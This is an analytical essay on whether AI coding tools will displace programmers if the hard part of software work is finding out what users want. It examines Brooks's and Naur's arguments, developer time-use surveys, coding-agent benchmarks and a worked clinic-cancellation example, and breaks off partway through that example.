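# Would automating software engineering displace programmers if the hard part is finding out what users want?

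## The argument that programmers are safe, and what it assumes

Since the early 2020s, AI systems have been able to write working code from a description in ordinary language, and programmers have argued about how many of them will keep their jobs. O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* rejects the prediction that AI will replace most programmers. Many programmers reject it too, often arguing that AI can write code but cannot do the hard part of the job, which is finding out what users want and stating it precisely.

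Stack Overflow's *The hardest part of building software is not coding, it's requirements* (2023), an essay on the blog of a question-and-answer site for programmers, makes the case from experience and concludes that AI "can't read your mind or tell you what you should want". In 15 years of work, the developer who wrote it had never needed more than two weeks to work out what was wrong with a piece of code. The lasting trouble came from instructions that were unclear, inconsistent or wrong. On one project, a web shop had to show each customer the legal terms for the chosen product and US state. The developer noticed that a customer could switch products partway through and end up with the wrong terms, and asked the client's senior executive whether to close the gap. The executive replied, "That will never happen," but a few weeks before launch the client's own tester reported it as a defect.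 Another team wanted to survey people about COVID-19 symptoms by text message. The developer asked what the program should do with replies that matched none of the options, and after enough questions of this kind the team dropped the plan.

The argument also circulates as a meme with many variants, quoted in *Will AI put me out of the job market?* (Ventaglio, 2023): to replace programmers, clients would have to describe accurately what they want, so "We are safe!" *Fearing the Wrong Thing* (Loukides, 2023) adds rough numbers. From a quick web search and his own observation, Loukides guessed that programmers spend at most 20% of their time writing code. If AI makes them 50% more efficient at it, they save about 10% of their working time.

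Software engineers have terms for the work described in the joke. A requirement is something the software must do, or a limit it must stay within, for its users or owners to accept it. In the web shop, for example, the terms on screen had to match the product. Elicitation is finding out requirements from people, documents and observation, including requirements that nobody has stated. An essay on the website of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, emphasizes implicit requirements, which are needs the user has but leaves out of the request. A specification is a written statement of what the software must do, precise enough to build from and check against. Writing one usually takes domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the field the software serves, such as payroll law or hospital scheduling.

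### Brooks and the nine-tenths rule

The argument is much older than the AI it now answers. Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, asked whether any single invention could make software costs fall as fast as the cost of computer hardware, and answered that none was in sight. Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, borrowed a distinction from Aristotle. The essential difficulties of software are those inherent in its nature: working out an exact and detailed structure of data, relationships and procedures. The accidental difficulties attend the making of software at a given time without being inherent in it, such as awkward programming languages or long waits for a slow machine. ("Accidental" here means incidental, with no suggestion of a mistake.)

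On this account, past progress had come from removing accidental difficulties. Most observers credited high-level languages, which spare programmers from writing machine-level instructions, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. The essential difficulties remained. Software has no repeated parts to simplify, it must conform to institutions and systems that different people designed without a common logic, its users keep wanting it changed, and nobody can draw it the way an architect draws a floor plan.

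Brooks ranked "deciding precisely what to build" as the hardest of the essential tasks and the one that does the most damage when it goes wrong. He wrote that clients do not know what they want and usually do not know which questions they must answer. Even a request to copy the old paper system is too simple, because nobody wants exactly that. He also held that a client, even with an engineer's help, cannot specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. He recommended building rough prototypes early and letting clients react to them.

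He backed this with arithmetic. If a share *a* of all effort goes on accidental work, and a tool makes that work *s* times faster, total output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

As the tool becomes infinitely fast, the factor by which productivity rises approaches 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the accidental share of the work. This is Amdahl's law. A tenfold gain would require *a* to be nine tenths. Brooks doubted that the share was anywhere near that high, and in 1995 he put it at "about half or less". Eliminating half the work would only double productivity, and eliminating Loukides's 20% would raise it by a quarter.

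That later figure was, by his own account, an opinion. *Against essential and accidental complexity*, a programmer's essay written in 2020 and updated in 2022, disputes it with two examples. The first is a routine job of collecting and sorting computer logs, in which the author could find almost no essential work. The second is Microsoft's Windows 2000 project, where about 5,000 people could merge at most about 100 changes a day because their merging tools were so poor. Brooks could not have counted such obstacles in 1986, since nobody then attempted the projects they ruled out. The objection seriously weakens his ceiling on productivity but has less effect on his claim about clients, which does not depend on any particular percentage.

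People who cite Brooks against AI also tend to read him too narrowly. His "essence" includes specifying, designing and testing the whole conceptual structure, and finding out what the client wants is one part of that work. His arithmetic therefore limits the gains from tools that only help programmers express a design they already have. He assumed that AI would be such a tool, because the hard thing was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it", and the AI he had in mind was speech recognition and systems of hand-written rules. A program that proposes, tests and revises a design is already doing part of the essential work.

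### Four premises

Brooks was writing about productivity, and drew no conclusion about employment. Getting from his essay to "programmers are safe" takes four premises.

1. Finding out and stating what is wanted is the limiting part of the work.
2. AI cannot do that part.
3. Programmers, rather than users or other staff, are the people who do it.
4. Demand for software grows enough to keep them employed.

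The argument that programmers are safe assumes that finding out what users want is the bottleneck, the stage that limits total output, so that speeding up the other stages adds little. If it takes only an hour a week, AI could do nearly everything else, and a handful of programmers could serve a great many clients. The argument also assumes that AI can't question a client as well as a person can. If it can, the difficulty of the questioning protects no one's job. Even if people must do the questioning, the argument assumes that programmers do it best. If a nurse or a product manager (the employee who decides what a product should do) does it as well, the work remains but passes to them.

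The easiest premise to miss is that demand for software will grow, which the argument needs even if its other premises are true. If coding takes half of a programmer's time, AI reduces this to nothing, and programmers spend the freed hours working out requirements for more projects, each programmer finishes twice as much software. Unless customers want twice as much, the industry needs fewer programmers. At Loukides's figure of 20%, customers need to want only a quarter more. The smaller the share of coding in the job, the less demand has to grow, but it always has to grow by some amount. Programmers might keep their jobs for unrelated reasons, such as laws that require a human signature, but this argument needs all four premises.

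The popular versions of the argument state two of its premises, that finding out what users want is the hard part and that AI cannot do it. *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise* relies on the claim that people cannot express accurately what they want. These claims don't establish who should help them. The Stack Overflow essay describes its author's career building from specifications that executives and product researchers wrote, which suggests that a good part of the specifying already happens outside the programming team. Loukides comes closer to stating the missing premises. He had "yet to see a programmer who was underworked", and expected programmers to spend their freed time with users, though he conceded that the industry had never been particularly good at understanding users' needs. Brooks himself thought that many organizations would gain most by giving office workers personal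 computers and spreadsheets and letting them solve their own problems.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) defend every step of this argument. They divide the work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that AI has compressed only the executing. They expect demand to grow because software is highly price elastic, meaning that a one percent fall in price raises purchases by much more than one percent. They also judge the elasticity of substitution between AI and engineers to be low. This measures how easily one input can replace another; below 1, the two are complements, and more of one makes the other more valuable. They doubt that users will write their own software, because the promoters of FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, programming languages from earlier decades, each promised something similar and it never happened. On this point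 they are less certain than their title suggests, writing "Maybe. But we'll bet against it." They also leave open whether today's engineers will fill tomorrow's roles.

### Displacement, jobs and tasks

Displacement is a fall in demand for programmers' labour caused by AI. It can take the form of layoffs, reduced hiring, lower total employment or lower pay, and any of these can occur without the others. For example, a firm can shrink without layoffs by not replacing people who leave, total employment can rise even if beginners cannot get hired, and pay can fall while headcount stays the same. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will probably slow hiring more than it causes layoffs, because dismissals require severance pay, hurt morale and lose the knowledge that lets staff use AI well, while ordinary turnover brings the same reduction within a few years. If they are right, the absence of mass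 layoffs is weak evidence that programmers are safe.

Some layoffs are weak evidence for or against the argument. Stack Overflow, for example, has cut staff as programmers took their questions to AI instead. Those workers lost their jobs because demand for the product fell, which could have happened even if AI could do none of their work.

A task is one piece of work, such as fixing a bug or drafting a test. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish three ways AI can change a stage of the work. AI augments a stage when the same human effort yields more. It partly automates a stage when it produces the output but a person must review it before it is useful. It fully automates a stage when no review is needed. A job can lose several tasks to full automation and still exist, because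 the remaining tasks can fill the day. So experiments that time programmers on a set assignment cannot by themselves show what will happen to employment.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "computer programmers" separately from software engineers, using the term roughly for people who write code to somebody else's design. Well before AI could code, that group was shrinking and earning much less than software engineers. Its decline fits the view that people who only write code are vulnerable, but it is weak evidence about people who also decide what to build.

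### What the tools do

Coding tools have changed so much since 2021 that a claim about what "AI" can do for a programmer needs a date. The earliest widely used kind was autocomplete, which suggests the next lines as the programmer types. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, previewed its Copilot tool in June 2021 and released it to the public a year later. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Chatbots could explain an error or draft a function, but the programmer still had to paste the code into place and run it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) puts autocomplete and chatbots in a single generation because in both cases the tool proposes text and the human carries out the work.

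A coding agent takes a task described in words and carries it out itself, editing files, running tests, reading the errors and revising over many steps. Agents that a developer supervises in real time, approving changes as they come, spread from early 2025 with products such as Cursor and Claude Code, and agents that work alone came soon after. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced one that a developer starts by assigning it an "issue", a written description of a fault or a wanted feature. The agent launches a machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, changes and tests it, and submits the result for review. Demirer and colleagues note that the boundary between supervised and independent agents has blurred, since the same product can work either way depending on the task's size and how closely the developer watches. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites an extreme case, a developer who runs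 about a hundred agents at once on one body of code without stopping to read what they write.

Somebody still has to write the issue that describes the task. Quispe and Xu build this into their economic model, in which an agent's output is worth nothing to a developer who cannot specify the task and verify the result. Because the model assumes this, their data cannot confirm that AI is unable to specify tasks.

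AI models have improved quickly at execution. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a real reported fault, given the report and the project's code. The best model solved 1.96% of its tasks in late 2023. By May 2025 the best score was above 70%, on a version whose tasks people had checked. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, now uses a different measure, the "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, though the plausible range for the newer model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

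METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), extended the measurements to much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Results are weaker where no automatic check exists. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Success is similarly uneven in OpenAI's estimates for its own research work, which put unaided success on tasks of two to four hours at 46% in October, double the March figure, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing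 the code that serves models to users (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) showed that agents can also rebuild entire programs without seeing the original source code. In that test, the existing program fully determines what the new one should do, and the agent has no client to interview.

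## How programmers divide their time

The usual evidence that coding is the easy part of the job is a 2019 study of Microsoft developers, *Today was a Good Day*, by Meyer, Barr and colleagues. It is based on 5,971 self-reports. The researchers spent four months asking developers how they had spent the previous workday, according to a summary by DX, a company that researches developers' working conditions. Wladawsky-Berger, who blogs about technology and work, reports that developers spent 15% of the day coding, 15% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% on email. "Coding" here included reading code as well as writing it. In earlier studies that the paper reviewed, coding took anywhere from 9% to 61% of developers' time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite both findings to argue that writing code was never the bottleneck.

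The figures make it hard to claim that programmers spend most of their time typing code. They are much weaker evidence for the argument's first premise, that finding out what users want is what limits the work, because programmers spend most of their remaining time on other things.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Estimates vary partly because researchers collect the data in different ways. Developers who fill in a survey have to remember or guess how they spent their time. An observer can see what developers do, but only for a few people and a short time. Logging software records exactly how long developers use an editor, but misses any thinking or talking they do away from the screen.

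*Software Developers' Perceptions of Productivity* (2015), a Never Work in Theory blog post about software research, describes an observational study in which developers spent 32.3% of their time coding and 3.9% debugging, whereas the Microsoft respondents reported nearly as much debugging as coding. The *Global Code Time Report*, which uses editor logs, gives a lower figure for coding, a median of roughly 50 minutes a workday, plus an estimated 41 minutes of reading, reviewing and browsing documentation in the editor. Meyer, Fritz and colleagues monitored the computers of 20 developers at four companies and found that they spent about a quarter of their working time on coding-related activities and another quarter on meetings, email and messages. They also describe two older studies, one of which found that coding took the most time and the other that reading documentation did.

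The definition of coding matters at least as much. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) gives a figure of 11% for coding in the narrow sense and another of more than 60% that includes debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Other researchers measure program comprehension, which means figuring out what existing code does. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) cites estimates of about 70% and about 58%, the second from a field study of 78 professionals at two Chinese companies. People read code while they write, debug and review it, so comprehension overlaps with those categories. A developer who reads a payment module all afternoon and then changes two lines could be recorded as coding for the whole afternoon or almost none of it, depending on how the questionnaire defines coding.

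One popular figure, that developers spend "just one hour per day" on coding, comes from an Amazon Web Services sales announcement for new features of its AI assistant (Fortune, 2024). Amazon said the rest of the day goes to tasks such as learning codebases, writing documentation, testing, managing deployments and fixing security holes. It did not list talking to users, and it was offering to automate much of the work it did list. Work other than coding is therefore not automatically safe from AI.

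### The share spent on requirements

Few researchers count the work on requirements separately. Meyer and colleagues had a category called "specification", which took 3% of a typical day. *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) used the same 15 categories with 192 software professionals who were working from home for many companies, and put specification at 5.5% in a first survey and 5.8% in a second. Kumar, Goel and colleagues surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 for *Time Warp* (2025). They drew up a list of 16 activities after interviewing 12 developers, and none covers finding out or writing down requirements. The nearest is "architecting and designing new systems", at about 6%.

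| Share of working time | Meyer and colleagues, typical day | *The Daily Life of Software Engineers*, first survey | Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17% | 18% | 11% |
| Debugging | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Meetings | 15% | 8% | 12% |
| Code review | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Specification | 3% | 5.5% | no such category |

All of these figures are self-reported. Only 8% of the developers Kumar and colleagues invited completed the survey, which ran during a security drive at Microsoft that may have changed what people were working on. The survey counted only work on new features as "coding", so the drop from 17% to 11% is not evidence of a trend.

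In a 40-hour week, 3% to 6% is between one and two and a half hours. That probably understates the time spent on requirements, since people also discuss them in meetings and by email. But even if every meeting and email were about what users want, the total would be 28% in the Microsoft study and 22% in the first of the two pandemic surveys. Programmers also learn some requirements while coding, as the Stack Overflow developer did on discovering the gap in the web shop's legal terms. None of these researchers timed such moments separately.

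Programmers' diaries also leave out analysts, product managers and anyone else who works on requirements. Studies of whole projects include them. *A field study of the requirements engineering practice in Australian software industry* (Sadraei, Aurum and colleagues, 2007) collects the earlier estimates. Two of these, based on their authors' experience, put requirements work at 5% or 6% of a project's effort or cost. A study of 15 project teams measured an average of 15.7%, and reported that successful teams spent 6.4% of project effort on elicitation alone. In another study, of 16 projects at one company, the shares varied so much that the researchers found no standard proportion. These figures are old, and they come from projects that often treated requirements as a separate phase. Still, the argument depends on how much effort goes into finding out what users want, and the closest of these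 measurements is small, at 6.4%.

Work that takes a small share of the effort can still delay a project. One of the experience-based estimates that Sadraei and colleagues cite puts requirements at about 5% of a project's effort but about a quarter of its duration. A team may wait weeks for a client to answer a question that took ten minutes to write. In that case, elicitation limits how soon the software is finished but provides very little paid work, so it may not keep all programmers employed even if it is the bottleneck.

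### Requirements and failed projects

Another argument for the premise is that bad requirements cause rework. Sadraei and colleagues cite an estimate that 40% to 50% of development effort is rework, meaning finding and correcting defects, and they describe requirements errors as the most numerous kind. If a good part of that rework comes from building the wrong thing, programmers lose several times as much time to misunderstanding users as they spend asking them what they want.

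NaPiRE (Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering) is the largest international survey of these problems. *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (2018) reports answers from 228 organisations in 10 countries. Organisations most often elicited requirements through interviews, facilitated meetings and prototypes, and they rarely changed a specification once they had written it. Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2017) reported from the same survey that respondents most often named incomplete or hidden requirements as a problem, followed by poor communication with the customer. That supports the programmers' complaint, but the survey asked specifically about requirements, so it can't show whether problems with requirements ruin more projects than bad code, unrealistic deadlines or a lack of money.

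Writers on software often cite the CHAOS report of the Standish Group, a consultancy. In 1994 the group reported that only about 16% of software projects succeeded, and the IT executives it surveyed put lack of user input and incomplete requirements near the top of the causes of failure. Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006) argued that the report's average cost overrun of 189% was far too high to be typical, given what other surveys had found. Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, objected to the definition of success, which required a project to meet its original forecasts of cost, time and features. Under that definition, a company that habitually overestimates its costs can look more successful than one that forecasts honestly. These criticisms concern the failure rate more than the list of causes, but the list is also weak evidence because it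 rests on executives' opinions.

### What agents have changed

Recent research on AI and programmers' time mostly reports whether people spend more or less time on a task, not how many hours they spend. One exception is *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), which asked 21 developers at the software company SAP to estimate how they divide a regular week. They estimated 29% for writing code, 17% for meetings, 14% for debugging and 10% for running tests. The study appeared in July 2026 but used GitHub Copilot with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the default, so it is a poor guide to work with current agents.

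Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. By the second survey, 82% said that AI had reduced the time they spent writing code. On average, respondents reported spending slightly more time reviewing and about the same time designing. Vella and Blincoe propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes. Their list of tasks did not include working out requirements, so the survey can't show whether engineers spent the time they saved with users.

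Screen recordings show a similar shift. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by METR, includes recordings of developers working on 74 issues. When they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time coding and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, reviewing the output, waiting for the AI and doing nothing visible.

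More recent accounts also describe new work around the code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build software engineering agents, most of whom also use such agents every day. One said that writing code "isn't the slow bit, it never was". The paper concludes that AI has exposed work that was always there and has also created new work in dealing with what agents produce. In the survey for *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of the 299 people who answered the question said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Some also described a point at which prompting and reviewing took more time than the agent saved.

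So far, the measured growth in programmers' work has been in checking and steering AI. That work employs programmers for now, but it could shrink as models improve and make fewer mistakes. This is a different reason to expect programmers to keep their jobs than the popular one, which is that finding out what users want is hard.

### Do decisions move upward?

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that data on how programmers divide their time can't settle whether automation would displace them. A survey may show that developers spend their days in meetings or debugging, but not what they do in the meetings or whether AI will soon do the debugging. Narayanan and Kapoor instead built their three-layer model from engineers' own accounts of which work resists automation. The layers are deciding (framing the problem, specifying and planning), executing (design and implementation) and delivering (testing,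 verification, integration and maintenance). Programmers move back and forth between these layers rather than completing them in order. All three require a deep understanding of the code, the business and the environment in which the software runs.

Brooks counted design among the essential difficulties, but in their model Narayanan and Kapoor put it in the layer that AI has already compressed. Understanding may not be purely human work either. They cite SWE-chat, a dataset of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents, in which the most common request was for help understanding existing code (19%), ahead of writing new code (13%). This fits their view that understanding takes a lot of effort, but it also shows that developers already use AI to help with it.

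Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will make more of the decisions over time, but they claim that people will then make higher-level ones. Once every firm can delegate a decision to AI, making it well gives none of them an advantage, so the decisions that still need people become the valuable ones. For example, a programmer who no longer chooses how to store appointments might decide how a clinic should handle cancellations, and later which clinics the product should serve. Since software keeps getting more complex, they see no limit to this process.

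Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) provide a partial test in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*. They first studied the 2025 writings of four expert early adopters, then surveyed a wider group in August and September 2026. Of the 171 agent users in the survey, 83% thought humans should mainly or entirely decide what a task must achieve, and 86% said the same of the final decision to ship. But respondents now shared with the agent two tasks that the early adopters had kept for themselves: judging which information matters for a task, and splitting work into pieces that a person can review. Only 54% still wanted people to take the lead in developing and criticising ideas for a specification or plan.

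This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, with people giving up lower-level decisions and keeping the top ones. But the evidence is limited, because the survey asked who *should* do each task, its respondents came largely from Germany and from the researchers' networks and LinkedIn groups, and the comparison with 2025 is based on four people.

Even if decisions do move to a higher level, fewer people may be needed to make them. In Scrum, a common way of organising software teams, a single "product owner" decides the requirements for the whole team. Ten programmers who each spend 6% of their time on specification together do 60% of one full-time job, so the amount of specification work would have to grow about seventeenfold to keep all ten busy on its own. Each higher-level decision also tends to affect more software. For example, choosing which clinics to serve settles the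 direction of many features. Competition would keep good decisions valuable, but a firm could pay a few people very well to make them.

The best reply is that one person can oversee only as many systems as they can understand. Someone who must know a hospital's scheduling system in depth before approving changes to it can't also answer for fifty other systems, however fast the agents work. Firms would then need people roughly in proportion to the number and complexity of the systems they run. This is a better reason to expect continued employment than the time spent finding out what users want, but it holds only while firms insist on that depth of understanding, because people can each look after more systems if they approve work without examining it closely. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 36% of agent users said that for many tasks they trusted their AI tools more than themselves,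 and heavier users were more likely to say so.

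## Why it is hard to say what software should do

People often fail to explain even a simple task that they understand well. In *Will AI Render Programming Obsolete?*, Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, describes a pilot study with pairs of people recruited online. The researchers taught one person in each pair a version of an averaging problem and checked that they understood it. That person then explained the task to their partner in their own words. Only about half of the partners could do it.

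Littman gives no sample size and doesn't say whether the partners could ask questions, which is how a programmer would normally catch a misunderstanding. Still, the senders had an easier job than most clients, because they knew exactly what the task was and nobody else had a say in it.

### What users leave out

Users leave out much of what they know because it seems obvious to them or because they have never put it into words. Requirements engineers call this tacit knowledge. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, define it as knowledge that a stakeholder (anyone with an interest in the software) has but withholds, sometimes without realising it. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, gives the example of a chemical company that moved the monitoring of its plant to a central control room. Managers got less control than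 they expected, because experienced operators had been spotting trouble early from new smells or changes in sound as they walked around the plant, which they couldn't do from the control room. An operator asked beforehand what the room should display might well have listed temperatures and pressures without thinking of smells.

People also commonly leave things out to save effort. *The Human--VLA Communication Gap* (2026) found that when a robot's task needed more steps, people did not lengthen their instructions in proportion. Where they could, they described the result they wanted and left the robot to work out the steps. Software requests have similar gaps. A request to sort some records, an example from BLOG@CACM's *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers*, leaves open which records to sort, by what, where to find them and how to present the result. Some of the answers may be scattered through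 documents, while others exist only in the heads of the people who designed the system.

Even when users state a requirement, they may use words that mean something else to a programmer. Shaw retells a case from the 1980s in which a computer controlled a chemical reactor. The requirement was "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were". To the engineers, the controlled variables included the temperature and pressure inside the reactor. The programmers thought they were values in the software, such as the setting of the valve that let in the catalyst. When a fault occurred just after the program had opened that valve, the program left it open and the reactor overheated.

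The effect of a vague request depends on who receives it. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), 62 people wrote requests for help across four tasks, including operating a robot remotely, and 178 others tried to act on them. Experts succeeded in 76% of their attempts and novices in 48%. Among the 321 requests that both groups attempted, cases where an expert succeeded and a novice failed were about three times as common as the reverse, so the gap was not due to experts getting clearer requests.

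Programmers are often novices in the field their software serves. Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A field study of the software design process for large systems*, interviewed staff on 17 large projects and examined three problems: too few people who knew the field, requirements that changed or conflicted, and poor communication. Johnson, in *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, a wiki page about the paper, notes that most of the systems were military and usually took hundreds of people five years or more. According to passages quoted there, about a third of the projects each had one senior engineer with remarkable control over the project's direction and outcome. These engineers stood out for their domain knowledge, which was expensive to acquire (a hundred million dollars, according to one remark quoted from the paper). Designers also needed descriptions of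 how people would use the system in practice, but customers seldom supplied them.

These were enormous projects, and a programmer can learn how a small business works much faster than how an air force does. The study supports the claim that understanding the user's field is scarce and valuable. But it also suggests that most programmers on those projects lacked that understanding, so it only partly supports the argument that programmers are safe.

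Domain knowledge can also hide requirements. Faßold, writing in a magazine for requirements engineers, recounts Berry's 1979 observation of a project that succeeded because of a lack of domain knowledge. Berry's explanation was that experts in a field make assumptions that none of them notices, and that these assumptions may conflict. An outsider asks the naive questions that expose them. This is one person's interpretation of one project, but it suggests that the knowledge that helps a listener fill a gap can also stop them from noticing it.

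### Disagreement and change

Most software has several kinds of user, who may want incompatible things or even disagree about what the problem is. Shaw describes eight experts who each proposed a different solution to malnutrition in Cali, Colombia. Nutritionists looked for the best diet available at current prices, agronomists wanted to grow more protein, public health specialists wanted cleaner water, and economists wanted to raise incomes. Each had a reasonable view of the problem, and asking any of them to be more precise would not have brought them closer to agreement.

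Users may also not want to describe how they really work if they rely on workarounds that differ from the official procedure, as Martine Devos points out in a comment on the page about the 1988 study. Devos also asks whether "the user" is the manager or the staff who deal with customers. If the manager writes the request, the software may enforce a procedure that nobody has followed for years.

People also learn what they want by using a first version. Brooks thought this made it impossible to specify software completely in advance, and others had noticed the problem before him. According to Breaux and Singhal, Winston Royce argued in 1970 that nobody experienced the requirements, as opposed to analysing them, until testing. By then the program existed, so mistakes in the requirements were expensive to fix. *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise* presents agile methods, in which programmers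 build in small steps and adjust to feedback, as the industry's answer.

This differs from tacit knowledge. The plant operators already knew what a change of sound meant, and a patient observer could have found it out. But a user who discovers after a month that a calendar would be more useful organized by room than by doctor may have had no preference before trying it.

Even a perfect specification goes out of date, since laws, prices and business partners change. Programmers can prepare for some changes by building in options that nobody needs yet. But Naur (1985) pointed out in *Programming as Theory Building* that somebody has to design, implement, test and describe each option, and that whether it is ever useful depends entirely on future events.

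Naur, a Danish computer scientist, was mainly interested in what programmers need to know to change a program well. He argued that they build up a "theory" of it, an understanding that lets them explain how each part relates to the outside world, justify why it is the way it is, and respond sensibly to a request for something new. In his main example, one group of programmers had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A second group wanted to extend it to handle a larger language. They had the full code, extensive documentation and notes on the design, but in several major cases they proposed additions that ignored the compiler's existing facilities and would have ruined its structure. The first group spotted the mistakes immediately and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's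 help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

Naur concluded that written material could never replace contact with people who understood the program. He thought nobody could reduce their understanding to rules, because it depends on recognising similarities between situations, much as people recognise faces or tunes. Computers now recognise faces without anyone having written down the rules, which weakens his argument as applied to AI. His evidence also consists of a few cases that he or his acquaintances had witnessed. Some recent evidence supports his view, however. Shaw reports that several papers at a 2026 software architecture conference used AI to work out a program's design from its code. The tools largely succeeded in finding the parts and their dependencies, but largely failed to recover the ideas behind that structure.

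### The work of being precise

Even a single user who knows exactly what they want, in a world that never changes, would have to state it precisely. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, Dijkstra (1979), one of the founders of computer science, argued that giving computers instructions in ordinary language would probably not spare people this work.

One of his reasons was that communicating is itself work, so a badly chosen way for people and machines to communicate can create more work for both rather than just moving it from one to the other. His other reason was that formal notation protects people from mistakes. A few simple rules determine whether a formula or a line of code is legitimate, and they exclude many kinds of nonsense. In ordinary language, he wrote, it is easy to make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". For example, "No cancellations within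 24 hours" sounds clear, but the 24 hours could run from the booking or up to the appointment.

Dijkstra also suspected that machines that took instructions in ordinary language would be as hard to make as they would be to use. Engineers have now made them, and they are easy to use for many small programs. His point about hidden nonsense still holds, because a program can run without errors and still be based on a sentence that its author never thought through.

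Programmers often put the argument more bluntly by saying that a sufficiently detailed specification is code. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post by the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez on the blog Haskell for all, applies this argument to coding agents. Its main example is Symphony, a program for managing such agents, which OpenAI presents as software that an agent can generate from a written specification. Gonzalez found that much of the specification reads like code. It lists the database fields and gives a formula for how long to wait before retrying a failed job (10 seconds at first, then twice as long each time, up to five minutes). Gonzalez argues that anyone who writes a specification precise enough to produce a working program reliably will end up with something similar. Yet when Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony from this specification in another programming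 language, the result had several bugs and then made no progress on a trivial test task.

The example only partly supports the conclusion. Symphony's specification is about a sixth as long as the code OpenAI supplies with it, so an agent that could build from it reliably would save people a lot of writing. One failed attempt in March 2026 isn't enough to tell whether the specification or the agent was at fault.

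*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* makes a more basic objection. Many different programs can satisfy the same specification, and a piece of code is only one of them. Suppose a client asks for a text box on a website that converts miles to kilometres. The request doesn't specify whether to multiply by 1.61 or 1.609, or where to show the answer. If the client would be happy with any reasonable program that fits the request, the specification is good enough, even though it is far from complete.

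This seems right, and it makes the slogan much weaker. Code has to settle every case the program will meet, but users only have to settle the ones they care about, as long as someone or something else fills in the rest sensibly. However, users often can't tell in advance which cases they care about. The essay also argues that programmers will still have to write specifications, because it seems impossible to get non-programmers to use formal languages successfully. That is a reason to expect work for programmers only while specifications must be in a formal language, or while AI can't do the translation.

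### A clinic's request

Suppose a clinic asks for software in which "patients can cancel appointments". Until now, patients have phoned, and a receptionist has used their own judgment to handle each call. The request leaves at least a dozen questions open.

| Question | Where the answer could come from |
|---|---|
| Should the program ask "Are you sure?" before it cancels? | Common practice |
| Should it send the patient a message to confirm the cancellation? | Common practice |
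| Should the appointment stay in the records, marked as cancelled, with the time and the name of whoever cancelled it? | Common practice |
| What happens if a receptionist is moving the appointment at the same moment? | Common practice |
| Which appointments come with other bookings, such as an interpreter, that someone must also cancel? | The clinic |
| Which appointments do nurses want to discuss by phone before a patient gives them up? | The clinic |
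| Where do receptionists keep the waiting list, and who updates it? | The clinic |
| How late can a patient cancel? | Not yet decided |
| Is there a fee for cancelling late, and who can waive it? | Not yet decided |
| Does the free slot go to the person who has waited longest or to the most urgent case? | Not yet decided |
| Who can cancel for a child, and what if the parents disagree? | Not yet decided |
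| What happens to patients who cancel again and again? | Not yet decided |

If each question had only two possible answers, 4,096 different programs would fit the request, and the clinic would be happy with many but not all of them.

A competent programmer or a good coding agent could answer the first four questions from common practice, without asking anybody. Those answers would be guesses, and usually good ones, but this clinic might be an exception. For example, sending a confirmation is standard, but a text message to a family's shared phone could reveal an appointment the patient wanted to keep private.

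The next three questions have answers, but the manager who wrote the request may not know them. The receptionist who phones the interpreter after each cancellation knows them, but may never mention the calls because they are routine. A programmer could find out by spending a morning at the front desk. The records might also show that the interpreter's bookings tend to disappear a few minutes after the patient's.

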